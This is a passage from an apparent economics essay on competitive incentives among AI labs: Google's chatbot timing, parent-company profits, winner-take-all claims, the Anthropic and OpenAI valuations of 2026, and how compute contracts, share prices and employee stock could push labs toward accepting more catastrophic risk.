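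Another possible explanation is that Google was waiting for chatbots to become reliable. Dean told staff that chatbots met a real need, but he immediately turned to their problems (9to5Google, 2022). If reliability was the obstacle, however, Google released Bard without waiting for a solution. In April 2023, when Bard was already in use, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that nobody in the field had yet solved the problem of chatbots making things up (Murray, 2023).

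A better version of this explanation is that Google learned from ChatGPT's popularity that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, so releasing one looked less damaging to Google's reputation than before. That would have been a reason to release Bard even if ChatGPT had posed no threat to search. Google's public record fits this explanation about as well as it fits fear of losing search profits, and both probably played a part.

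Bureaucracy is another possible explanation, since a large organisation can fail to use a good invention without anyone deciding to protect the existing business. Brin's remark that Google did not take its own discovery seriously seems to describe a misjudgment more than a calculation. But a company that was merely slow would also have responded slowly, and Google demonstrated a rival chatbot within about three months. The threat may have overcome the bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) describes both founders becoming more involved again in Google's AI work, with Brin programming and Larry Page in a more strategic role.

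There is less evidence for the replacement effect itself. In these accounts, executives worried about Google's reputation, not about chatbots taking clicks from its advertisements, though they would have had little reason to mention the advertisements even if they were worried. Elias (2023) reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* that by March 2023 they had begun to distinguish Bard from search, after first presenting it largely as a search service. They may have been protecting search profits, or admitting that Bard was not very good at search.

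Google's mistakes in this period also embarrassed the company but did not threaten its survival. They are good evidence that a rival's success can make an established firm release products sooner and test them less. It is less clear whether the same firm would also accept a greater risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would harm it far more than a bad demonstration.

### What kind of profits the parent has

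A lab with a profitable parent may be more careful than a stand-alone lab, which has only the prize to lose. This depends on what would happen to the parent's profits if another lab won.

Search profits are the most exposed, because a good enough chatbot answers the questions that people would otherwise type into a search engine. Social networks may be safer because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, their value comes from connecting users, which a better AI model does not do by itself, though it could still compete for people's time. Cloud computing might benefit from a rival's success, since a successful lab needs a lot of computing power and may rent it from a competitor's parent company. Alphabet profits from both search and cloud computing, so a rival's victory could hurt one part of the company and help another.

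Large technology companies have also invested in labs they do not control, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. Like the bridge company with shares in its rival, such an investor would get part of the prize if its own models lost to the lab's, so it has less reason to take risks to win.

A company whose profits are under threat can also defend them without inventing anything. The Department of Justice (2025) says Google used its monopoly profits to buy preferential treatment for its search engine, which shut out potential competitors. Such contracts make existing profits more secure, which reduces the pressure to race. In September 2025, a federal court banned Google's exclusive contracts but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The ban may benefit search users,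 but by the logic of the tunnel example it also gives Google more reason to hurry with AI, because rivals can now reach its customers more easily.

### Separating a lab from its parent

Suppose the bridge company turns its tunnel project into an independent firm. The new firm has no tolls to lose, so it accepts a hazard of 13 percent. If the company had kept the project, with $100 million in tolls, it would have accepted 1.3 percent if the tolls were safe from rivals, 5.0 percent if half were at risk and 13 percent if all of them were. The independent firm therefore takes much more risk than the company would have taken with secure tolls, but no more than it would have taken if a rival could take them all.

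Separation also limits what victims of an accident can recover. Suppose an accident would destroy the project and do $80 million of damage to other people, but leave the bridge standing. If the tolls are safe from rivals and the company must pay for the damage, it accepts a hazard of only 1.6 percent. The independent firm would be unable to pay the damages, so it still accepts 13 percent. A parent company might get the same protection without full separation by putting the lab in a limited-liability subsidiary, if the courts respected the arrangement.

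A lab that split from Google would also have no older product to protect, so it could release a chatbot without worrying about search advertising or the search engine's reputation. If either concern held Google back before 2022, a separate lab with the same technology might have released a chatbot earlier.

The argument for the opposite conclusion starts with Gilbert and Newbery's point that winning is worth more to a monopolist whose profits are under threat than to an independent newcomer. That is why the cement monopolist would pay $900 a day for the kiln and the newcomer only $800. An independent lab would have no reason to protect its former parent's search profits and might spend less on the race. But the former parent would still want to protect those profits, and it could start another lab. In Gan's baseline, an extra lab makes every lab less willing to wait, so the industry could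 move faster than before.

Losing the parent's money could slow a lab down, at least for a while. Brin credits Google's recovery partly to its own chips, which it has been developing for about 12 years, and to its long investment in data centres. An independent lab would have to rent or buy these. But a promising lab would probably not be short of money for long. Shapiro notes that venture capital has weakened the old argument that only large firms can afford research, and Goldstein and Salib point out that investors backed OpenAI and Anthropic despite Google's obvious advantages. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion.

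The source of a lab's funding may matter more than the amount. Arrow observed that a large corporation with many small research projects insures itself, because one failure does it little harm. A lab with such a parent can afford a delay, while an independent lab that pauses has to persuade outside investors to keep funding it. Arrow also warned that insurance against failure weakens the incentive to succeed. He considered this a drawback, but in a dangerous race a weaker incentive could make a lab more careful. The protection is less helpful if the parent uses its safe profits to fund a larger gamble, as UBS and AIG did before 2008. The biggest technology companies have also now committed too much to AI for it to count as one of Arrow's small projects.

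Separating the AI lab from a company like Alphabet would probably make the lab move faster, as long as much of the parent's profit could survive another lab's victory. The independent lab would lose a reason for caution, and outside investors could replace most of the lost funding. If AI came to threaten nearly everything the parent earns, keeping the lab inside would no longer make it more careful, because the parent would have a strong reason to spend its remaining profits on winning.

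## Whether one lab would take the profits, and what lab valuations assume

An independent lab has more reason to hurry than one inside a profitable company, but only if the race determines how much each lab earns afterwards. People who call AI a winner-take-all market usually combine three claims, each of which can be true without the others: AI will yield large rents, the leading lab will get most of them, and its lead will last.

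Suppose AI labs can together earn rents of $300 billion a year, which are worth $3 trillion at an interest rate of 10 percent. If three labs each keep a third of the customers whatever happens, no lab has to win the race to get its share of the rents. If the lab with the best model takes all $300 billion, but the race starts again every year, then winning this year's race is worth $273 billion, a prize share of 9 percent. If the winner keeps its lead for ten years, the prize share is 61 percent.

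A stand-alone lab with no secure rents accepts the same hazard whatever the size of the prize, so its speed depends mostly on whether the leader gets the profits and how long it keeps them.

### Why a lead might last

Training a frontier model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the lab with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if training a frontier model costs $1 billion today, it would cost about $80 billion in five years, and few companies could pay for it.

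High fixed costs can also lead labs to keep operating at a loss in the hope that their rivals quit first. Suppose two labs sell identical models, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. A single seller would earn $30 billion a year beyond the cost of running the model, but two would undercut each other until their prices only covered that cost, so each loses $10 billion a year. If one quits, the other earns $20 billion a year after training costs, which is worth $200 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent. Either lab might accept years of losses for that. Thin margins today are therefore compatible with large profits later, although the survivor keeps those profits only if no rival can return when it raises its prices.

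AI now helps build its successors, which might let a leading lab pull away. Huamani attributes much of the recent pace of progress to models that help build the next version. Anthropic warned in its November 2 filing that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met the definition. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

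Faster progress does not automatically lengthen a lab's lead. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another and both go through the same stages. If capability doubles every year on some measure, the leader's model is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI researchers speed this up to a doubling every three months, the leader's model is four times as capable, and customers might pay much more for the difference. But the follower still reaches each stage six months later. The lead grows only if the leader gains something that the follower doesn't get when it reaches the same stage, for example by spending its profits on more chips or keeping its best model for its own researchers. It shrinks if the follower learns from what the leader releases.

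Customers may also find it hard to leave. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to move from selling access to models towards selling products and "digital workers", AI agents that a company embeds in its teams. Such an agent would learn things about the business that nobody had written down, which would make it hard to replace. According to PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, contracts hold Anthropic's business customers in place, while consumers stay mostly out of habit.

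In June, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's *net revenue retention* at 140 percent. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported a figure of about 900 percent in its filing, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is only limited evidence of lock-in, because a customer can buy much more during a boom and still switch the next year.

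Lock-in could also benefit several labs at once. If two labs each sign up 500 of 1,000 companies and no company ever leaves, both labs have secure rents. They have a reason to hurry while the companies are still choosing, but much less reason afterwards. Lock-in is therefore stronger evidence that profits will last than that one lab will get them.

### Why rivals might share the profits or compete them away

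So far, leads have not lasted. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, an average of about $3.3 billion a quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. The companies may not count revenue in the same way, but the order clearly changed. Google had earlier lost an even bigger lead in the years after it invented the transformer.

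The lab that fell behind also kept growing. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, while Nolan reports growth of 47 percent at Anthropic. If the leader were already taking nearly everything, the follower's revenue would be falling, or at least growing much more slowly.

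Labs still compete fiercely for particular customers. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI then pursued the same market. Its president said in November that most of its revenue now came from businesses, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

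Narayanan and Kapur think this kind of competition will eventually push the price of using a model down to the cost of running it. They rely on a standard result in economics, the *Bertrand paradox*: when two or more firms with the same costs sell the same product, each gains by slightly undercutting the others, until none makes a profit. They argue that AI models come unusually close to meeting these conditions. At least three labs make models of similar quality, their costs are similar, and software that routes requests between providers makes switching easy.

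Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover that investment over five years at a thin net margin of 5 percent. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current annual output. Narayanan and Kapur still expect AI to create enormous value, but they doubt that companies selling only access to models can keep much of it.

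Cheaper models limit prices too. Many are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare a popular Chinese open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens (pieces of text), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Customers who need the better model will pay the difference, but a lab that raised its prices far enough would lose every customer whose work the cheaper model could do. One commenter on their essay, who co-wrote a proposal for a European AI laboratory, objected that Chinese open models are falling further behind in independent tests. If the gap keeps widening, these models will do less to hold prices down.

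In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today will cost 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year. A lab that is six months ahead can charge a high price for what only its model can do, but it cannot keep charging that price for the same model for long.

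Revenue has not yet fallen with prices, because customers buy more and move to newer models. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million, according to Nolan, but its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. This fits a market in which labs earn good money from each new model but must keep replacing it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead, but by 1980 it needed a rescue.

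### Profits that go to suppliers and customers

Other industries have also created more value than they kept. Catalini, a research scientist at MIT Sloan, cites estimates that American railways in 1890 earned their owners a return of 3.5 percent a year, while the return to society was 48 percent. Manufacturers, shippers and landowners got most of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapur found a similar pattern in telecoms, electricity and airlines. But they mention that a colleague, Mihir Kshirsagar, thinks regulation, not competition, was the main reason railways and utilities kept so little. They also name two exceptions, cloud computing and the chipmaker TSMC, which need expensive infrastructure but do not have thin margins.

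In AI, many of the rents may go to the companies that supply the chips and data centres. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the labs as caught between customers who can switch at once and suppliers with few competitors. They cite a projection that AI chips would use 60 percent of the output of TSMC's advanced N3 production lines in 2026, up from 9 percent in 2025. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss partly on $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. The $5 billion was almost 30 percent of its revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Some of that covers the cost of Microsoft's data centres, so not all of it is rent.

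Investors expect suppliers to earn a large share of the profits from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the chipmaker Nvidia's value at $3.6 trillion that November, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Nvidia can sell to every lab, so it can do well whichever one wins.

Expensive suppliers would not necessarily slow the labs down, since a smaller prize does not make a lab with no other profits more careful. Close rivals and customers who switch easily have a different effect, because they reduce the prize share as well as the prize. A lab still has reason to hurry this year to win customers who will move to next year's best model, but much less than if those customers would never move again.

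The evidence so far suggests that a few labs lead and that their order keeps changing. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have found it hard to keep up despite almost unlimited resources, so the leading group may be difficult to join. A lab might still pull away from the group if it sped up its own research in a way that others could not copy, though Narayanan and Kapur consider that highly implausible. Anthropic's statement about its own acceleration makes very fast progress harder to dismiss, but OpenAI and Google could speed up in the same way.

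### What executives have said about the prize

According to TechCrunch, which obtained Anthropic's 2023 funding pitch, Anthropic told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This combines the second and third claims, since the leaders would pull away and stay ahead. But Anthropic wrote "companies", so it was not predicting a single winner.

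The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, so a partial test is possible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all still at the frontier, while Meta and xAI are struggling, so the idea of a leading group that is hard to catch has held up fairly well. Within that group, no lab has become hard for the others to catch. It is too early to judge the next cycles. Anthropic also wrote the pitch to raise money, so it is better evidence of what the company thought investors would pay for than of what its founders privately expected.

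Executives at larger companies have said they see more risk in investing too little in AI than in investing too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that for Google the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater, and that the company could find other uses for extra data centres. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on the *Access* podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was higher on the other side.

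These statements are about wasted money, not accidents. Suppose a company can spend an extra $50 billion on data centres, and would recover $30 billion of it if demand disappointed. If demand boomed and the company hadn't built them, it would miss out on $200 billion of profits. It should therefore build if it thinks the chance of a boom is more than about 9 percent. This calculation doesn't assume that one company would take all the profits. The company could lose the $200 billion because it had too few computers to serve its own customers. Pichai's and Zuckerberg's remarks show that both expected large profits from AI, but not that they expected one company to get them.

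The boldest claim is that Anthropic might one day be the only private company left in the world. Catalini reports that on the *All-In* podcast, the investor Gavin Baker attributed this idea to Dario Amodei. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, flatly denied it, and according to Catalini, Amodei responded without directly addressing it. Amodei may never have said it, so the second-hand report is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect.

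Catalini also thinks that such an outcome would be self-defeating. Governments would be among the customers most eager for very powerful AI, and they can force a company to give them access or take the company over. A lab that wanted to stay private would have to be "successful, but not too successful". If so, no private owner would be allowed to keep the largest imaginable prize, and investors should value it at much less than the economy the lab would control.

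### What is left after current profits

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, in the largest share sale ever. According to ABC News, the shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, valuing it at about $1.75 trillion. Its last private funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

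Some reports gave a much lower valuation for the first day. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) seems to count fewer shares. The filing lists about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and these would be worth $1.27 trillion at the closing price. Options and shares promised to employees bring the total to 15.9 billion. The $1.75 trillion figure implies about 18 billion shares, so it must include others, perhaps from the larger offering, a private sale to business partners and notes that convert into shares. The $1.75 trillion figure is better for comparison with profits, because everyone who will end up with shares has a claim on the profits.

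To see how much of that value rests on growth, suppose that Anthropic's profit stayed at its current level forever and the interest rate was 10 percent. The answer depends on what counts as profit, so the table uses three quarterly measures, each multiplied by four:

| Measure of profit | Yearly amount | Value at 10% | Share of $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result, third quarter | −$2.3 billion | None | 0% |
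| Operating profit, second quarter | $3.9 billion | $39 billion | 2% |
| Adjusted operating profit, third quarter | $10.2 billion | $102 billion | 6% |

The adjusted figure comes from the 15 percent margin Nolan reports. It leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the owners, and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. All three measures are before tax. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the adjusted profit would be worth about $203 billion, still 12 percent of the total.

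Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, according to Nolan. The public share sale and the sale to business partners brought in roughly another $105 billion. Little of this money is spare, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if all of the money were spare, about $1.4 trillion of the company's value, or 80 percent, would still depend on growth.

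Investors could pay this price without expecting anything impossible. If Anthropic broke even for five years and then earned a steady profit forever, that profit would have to be about $282 billion a year to justify the price, compared with Alphabet's operating income, which is running at about $162 billion a year. With a margin of 30 percent, Anthropic would need revenue of about $940 billion a year. That is 14 times its current rate, or growth of 69 percent a year for five years. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, though growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

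To reach that revenue, Anthropic would need nearly all of the market if customers spent $1 trillion a year on AI, but less than a fifth if they spent $5 trillion. In the second case, several other labs could be as large. We can't tell from the share price alone which case investors expect.

### OpenAI's valuation

OpenAI has no operating profit on which to base a valuation. Landymore puts its operating loss at more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. An earlier report of a $13.5 billion quarterly loss may have used a different definition. Either way, investors who pay more for OpenAI than its existing assets are worth are betting on later profits.

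In early November 2026, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) notes that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) quotes sources who called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing.

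OpenAI's valuation is about 31 times its annualized quarterly revenue, and Anthropic's is about 26 times. Investors pay slightly more for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue, even though OpenAI has fallen behind and is losing more money. If they were sure Anthropic had already won, they would value OpenAI at far less than $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's price would have suffered even if Anthropic had not existed. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. Its lower price therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic gained at its expense.

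### One winner or several

Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $3 trillion in November. If investors think one of the two will take the whole $3 trillion prize, and that Anthropic has a 58 percent chance of winning it, then Anthropic is worth about $1.75 trillion and OpenAI about $1.25 trillion. Investors could arrive at the same two prices if they were certain that both labs would last and that Anthropic would earn somewhat more.

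The risk that each lab should accept is very different, however. The table shows the highest acceptable hazard for Anthropic if a shortcut would raise its chance of winning by five percentage points:

| What investors expect | Anthropic's secure rents | Prize | Acceptable hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab takes everything | None | $3 trillion | 7.9% |
| Half of the value depends on winning | $875 billion | $1.5 trillion | 4.1% |
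| Both labs keep their profits | $1.75 trillion | None | 0% |

Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion in every row, so a regulator could not work out from its market value alone whether its owners had a financial reason to take a 7 percent risk or to take none. Adding Google, or the possibility that neither lab wins, would change the numbers, but the regulator would still be unable to tell.

Many investors do not need an opinion on this. A fund that owns 1 percent of each company has a stake worth $30 billion in all three cases, so its return does not depend on which company wins, as long as one does. Investors also bought only a small part of each company in November, so the buyers may have been more optimistic than most people who considered investing. The shares in Anthropic's public offering were about 5 percent of the total, and the new money in OpenAI was a little over 1 percent of its valuation.

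We could learn more about how many winners investors expect from changes in the labs' valuations than from their level. If investors expect one winner, news of a breakthrough at Anthropic should raise Anthropic's value and lower OpenAI's by a similar amount. If they expect several, a breakthrough at one lab might raise both values, because it also suggests that AI in general will be more useful. This is hard to test because the same announcement usually contains news about both the leader and the market. OpenAI's shares also don't trade on a stock exchange, so nobody can follow their price from day to day.

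Prices of *options*, contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price later, could also help. Options that pay off after extreme price changes should cost more for a company that will be worth either $3 trillion or nothing than for one that will be worth about $1.75 trillion. But high option prices could also reflect doubts about how useful AI will be, or about whether a crash is coming. Those doubts would apply even if the labs expected to share the market equally.

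### Racing for a prize that does not exist

A lab acts on its leaders' expectations, which can be wrong. Suppose two labs will each be worth $1.5 trillion whichever one gets ahead, because customers want more than one supplier. But the leaders of both believe the winner will get $3 trillion and the loser nothing. Each lab can take a shortcut that raises its chance of getting ahead from 50 to 60 percent but carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would ruin both.

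A lab calculates that taking the shortcut alone would make it worth 0.9 × 0.6 × $3 trillion, or $1.62 trillion, so it goes ahead. In fact, doing so makes it worth 0.9 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.35 trillion, a loss of $150 billion. If both labs take the shortcut, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of a disaster rises to 19 percent. Each is then worth about $1.2 trillion, having lost $285 billion in a race that could not have raised its profits.

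The leaders don't have to be sure of the prize. Suppose they think there is a chance w that the market is winner-take-all, and that otherwise both labs will be worth $1.5 trillion. The shortcut then looks worthwhile to a lab acting alone if

0.9 × ($1.5 trillion + w × $0.3 trillion) > $1.5 trillion

which is true when w is above 56 percent. If the shortcut carried a 5 percent risk instead of 10, a w of 26 percent would be enough. A lab's leaders could therefore think that winner-take-all was probably false and still find the shortcut worth taking.

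In Gan's model, too, labs hurry even if they expect only a quarter of the industry's value to depend on who wins. The danger comes from the speed they choose, so it would be just as great if their expectation were wrong.

Experience may correct such a mistake only slowly. A lab that releases the best model gains customers for a few months, just as it would at the start of a permanent lead. When a rival catches up, the lab's leaders can conclude either that leads are short or that the decisive race is still to come. The second conclusion is hard to refute while more powerful models keep coming. In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic placed the decisive models two or three years in the future, and someone who believes in a decisive model today can do the same.

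## How a high valuation could change a lab's pace

A lab's leaders set its pace, so a high valuation affects that pace only if they would choose a different one at a different valuation. If leaders and investors both expect huge profits from winning the race, the lab will hurry and its shares will be expensive, even if the leaders never look at the share price. In that case, the lab's speed and its valuation would both result from the expected profits.

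In the formula, the acceptable hazard depends on a firm's secure rents, the prize and the odds of winning it, but not on the firm's share price. A high valuation can therefore affect a lab's pace only by changing one of those quantities or what the people in charge want.

### Telling a cause from a symptom

The cleanest test would be a change in funding conditions that had nothing to do with AI. Suppose interest rates rise and a lab's shares lose 30 percent of their value. If its secure rents and its prize would arrive at about the same time, higher rates shrink both by the same proportion and the acceptable hazard stays where it was. A lab that changed its pace anyway would be reacting to the share price or to the cost of raising money. Not every event is this informative:

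| Event | If the price is only a symptom | If the price has an effect of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise, but the outlook for AI stays the same | The lab keeps its pace | The lab changes its pace, especially if it depends on selling shares |
| A boom lifts the shares, but the lab's leaders expect no more than before | The lab keeps its pace | The lab changes its pace, for example by buying more chips |
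| New evidence suggests that leads in AI are short | The lab slows down | The lab slows down |

Economists have used such shocks before. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986, and Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that oil companies then cut investment in their non-oil businesses. The outlook for those businesses had not obviously changed, so the shortage of cash itself seems to have reduced investment.

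Anthropic's first days on the stock market could provide a similar test. Its shares fell about 10 percent on the second day, when shares of large technology and chip companies also fell, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Within four sessions, Anthropic's shares were below their offer price of $83. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, gives rising government bond yields as one reason for the decline.

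But investors were also asking whether AI spending would pay off soon enough, which is a doubt about the expected profits. Anthropic had also already sold its shares, and it cannot quickly change its orders for computing power. A fair test would take a year or more and compare Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which can draw on Alphabet's profits. If funding affects a lab's pace, Anthropic should react more strongly than Google DeepMind.

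### Cheap shares and computing power

A high share price lets a lab raise money without giving up much ownership. Anthropic's public offering brought in $93.5 billion after its underwriters bought extra shares, Reuters reports. At $83 a share, that meant selling about 6 percent of the company. At a tenth of the price, raising the same sum would have meant selling about 40 percent, and the existing owners might have refused. With the money, a lab can buy more chips and train its next model sooner.

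However, a high valuation gives a lab a reason to raise money, not a reason to spend it on training. A company that sells shares for twice what they are worth benefits its existing owners even if it leaves the cash in the bank. The banks that Saunders and Wilson studied used high valuations partly to build up capital. A lab with large cash reserves can also wait without running out of money.

Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money before it listed. Mowshowitz calculates from the original filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, four times what it cost to serve customers. Its revenue of $16.28 billion in those six months could cover both.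 Raising money cheaply by selling shares may therefore have mattered more as security than as a way to pay for computing, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a lab that has $131 billion.

### Contracts that a lab must keep paying

Anthropic's obligations for computing and other purchases come to about $900 billion and run until 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so without growth it could not cover the first year's payments, and it must also pay its staff.

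Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and in June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

These contracts work much like the bridge company's debt, because the suppliers would bear part of the loss if a gamble ruined the lab.

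How much a delay would hurt depends on the lab's growth and cash. If revenue grows by 10 percent a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $87 billion over the next year. If it lost one quarter's growth by postponing a model, it would take in about $79 billion, still more than the payments due. It also had roughly $250 billion available after the listing, counting a credit line. On these numbers, Anthropic can afford a delay of a few months, though a long pause during a slump would be much harder.

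The contracts also require Anthropic to pay for chips but not to use them for capability research. While demand is strong, a lab that slows its training can use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. When demand is weak, it may have to attract customers for idle chips, most obviously by offering a better model. The pressure to hurry is therefore greatest after a boom ends. Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch between its chip commitments and its revenue by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If enough customers sign, part of its future revenue will no longer depend on having the newest model.

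### Growing into the share price

The economist Michael Jensen described another kind of pressure in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005). He called shares overvalued when a company could not, except by luck, perform well enough to justify their price. If executives admit this, the price collapses. Many instead try to keep it up, at first with acquisitions and risky investments and eventually, in some cases, with fraud. Jensen's main example was the energy company Enron, which he thought was worth perhaps $30 billion when investors valued it at nearly $70 billion. Its managers destroyed the underlying business while trying to defend the inflated price.

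In the drug developer example, a high valuation could lead an executive to accept more risk. The company's one-in-three chance at the patent is worth $100 million. Suppose investors think it has an even chance and value it at $150 million, and it must soon publish its progress. If it has skipped the safety trial by then, investors will go on believing this. Otherwise, they will see their mistake and the shares will fall to $100 million. An executive who cares about the company's real value would accept a risk of ruin of up to 17 percent, as before, but one who cares about next year's share price would accept up to 33 percent, because a two-thirds chance of $150 million is worth $100 million on average.

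The usual remedies do not work well when a company is overvalued. A buyer can profit by taking over an undervalued company and running it better, but not by buying an overvalued one and correcting its price. Jensen also thought paying executives in shares made matters worse, because it gave them more reason to keep the price up.

Jensen's argument applies to a lab only if its shares are overvalued, which nobody can know yet. Anthropic needs extraordinary growth to justify its first-day price. It says in its prospectus that it expects its growth rate to decline over time, but a slower rate could still be enough. If the shares were overvalued, their fall after the listing should have reduced the pressure to justify their price, but the bills for computing power stayed the same. Greater caution at a lab after its shares fell would fit Jensen's account, while greater recklessness would fit the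 argument about contracts.

No AI lab's case is as clear as Enron's. OpenAI had to lower its revenue figure by $20 billion in October, so labs can fall short of what they tell investors, but the revision does not show that OpenAI took more risk to catch up.

### Founders and staff who own shares

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very unequal. Each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the share price will react if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are bad for profits. Everyone at the company will then see how much the decision lowered the value of their shares.

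Owning shares can also make people careful. An employee with $44 million in one company has much more to lose from its collapse than an investor who owns a little of everything, and another $44 million would probably change that employee's life less than the first did. So the shares staff already own discourage them from gambling with the whole company. But stock options pay only if the price rises above a set level, so an employee whose options are worthless at today's price loses nothing on them if the gamble fails.

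The best-known case of staff using their power happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him. Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dispute put that sale in doubt.

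The employees had motives besides money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had explained itself badly. The dispute wasn't about whether to delay a particular model, but it showed that a board with full legal control could not exercise that control when the staff and the main supplier of computing power were both prepared to leave.

Huamani reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, although the promise is voluntary. This reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but a founder with plans for the money might still want the price to rise. Owning shares also doesn't stop everyone from speaking out. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

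### Investors who follow the leader

If investors move their money to whichever lab is ahead, a lab that falls behind loses customers and then also loses the funds it needs to catch up. In a forum post proposing an industry regulator for AI, Mark argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and risks losing the investors who would pay for the next generation's computing power.

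In Gan's model, this would raise the contest sensitivity. If investors' response doubled it from 7.5 to 15 percent a month, a lab would wait a month only if the delay was worth 15.8 percent, up from 8.3 percent.

The evidence that investors behave this way is mixed. In November 2026, after Anthropic had overtaken it, OpenAI raised $15 billion at a slightly higher price per dollar of revenue. Investors who wanted to own only the leader would have refused. Funding a lab that is behind can make sense while more than one lab is still in contention.

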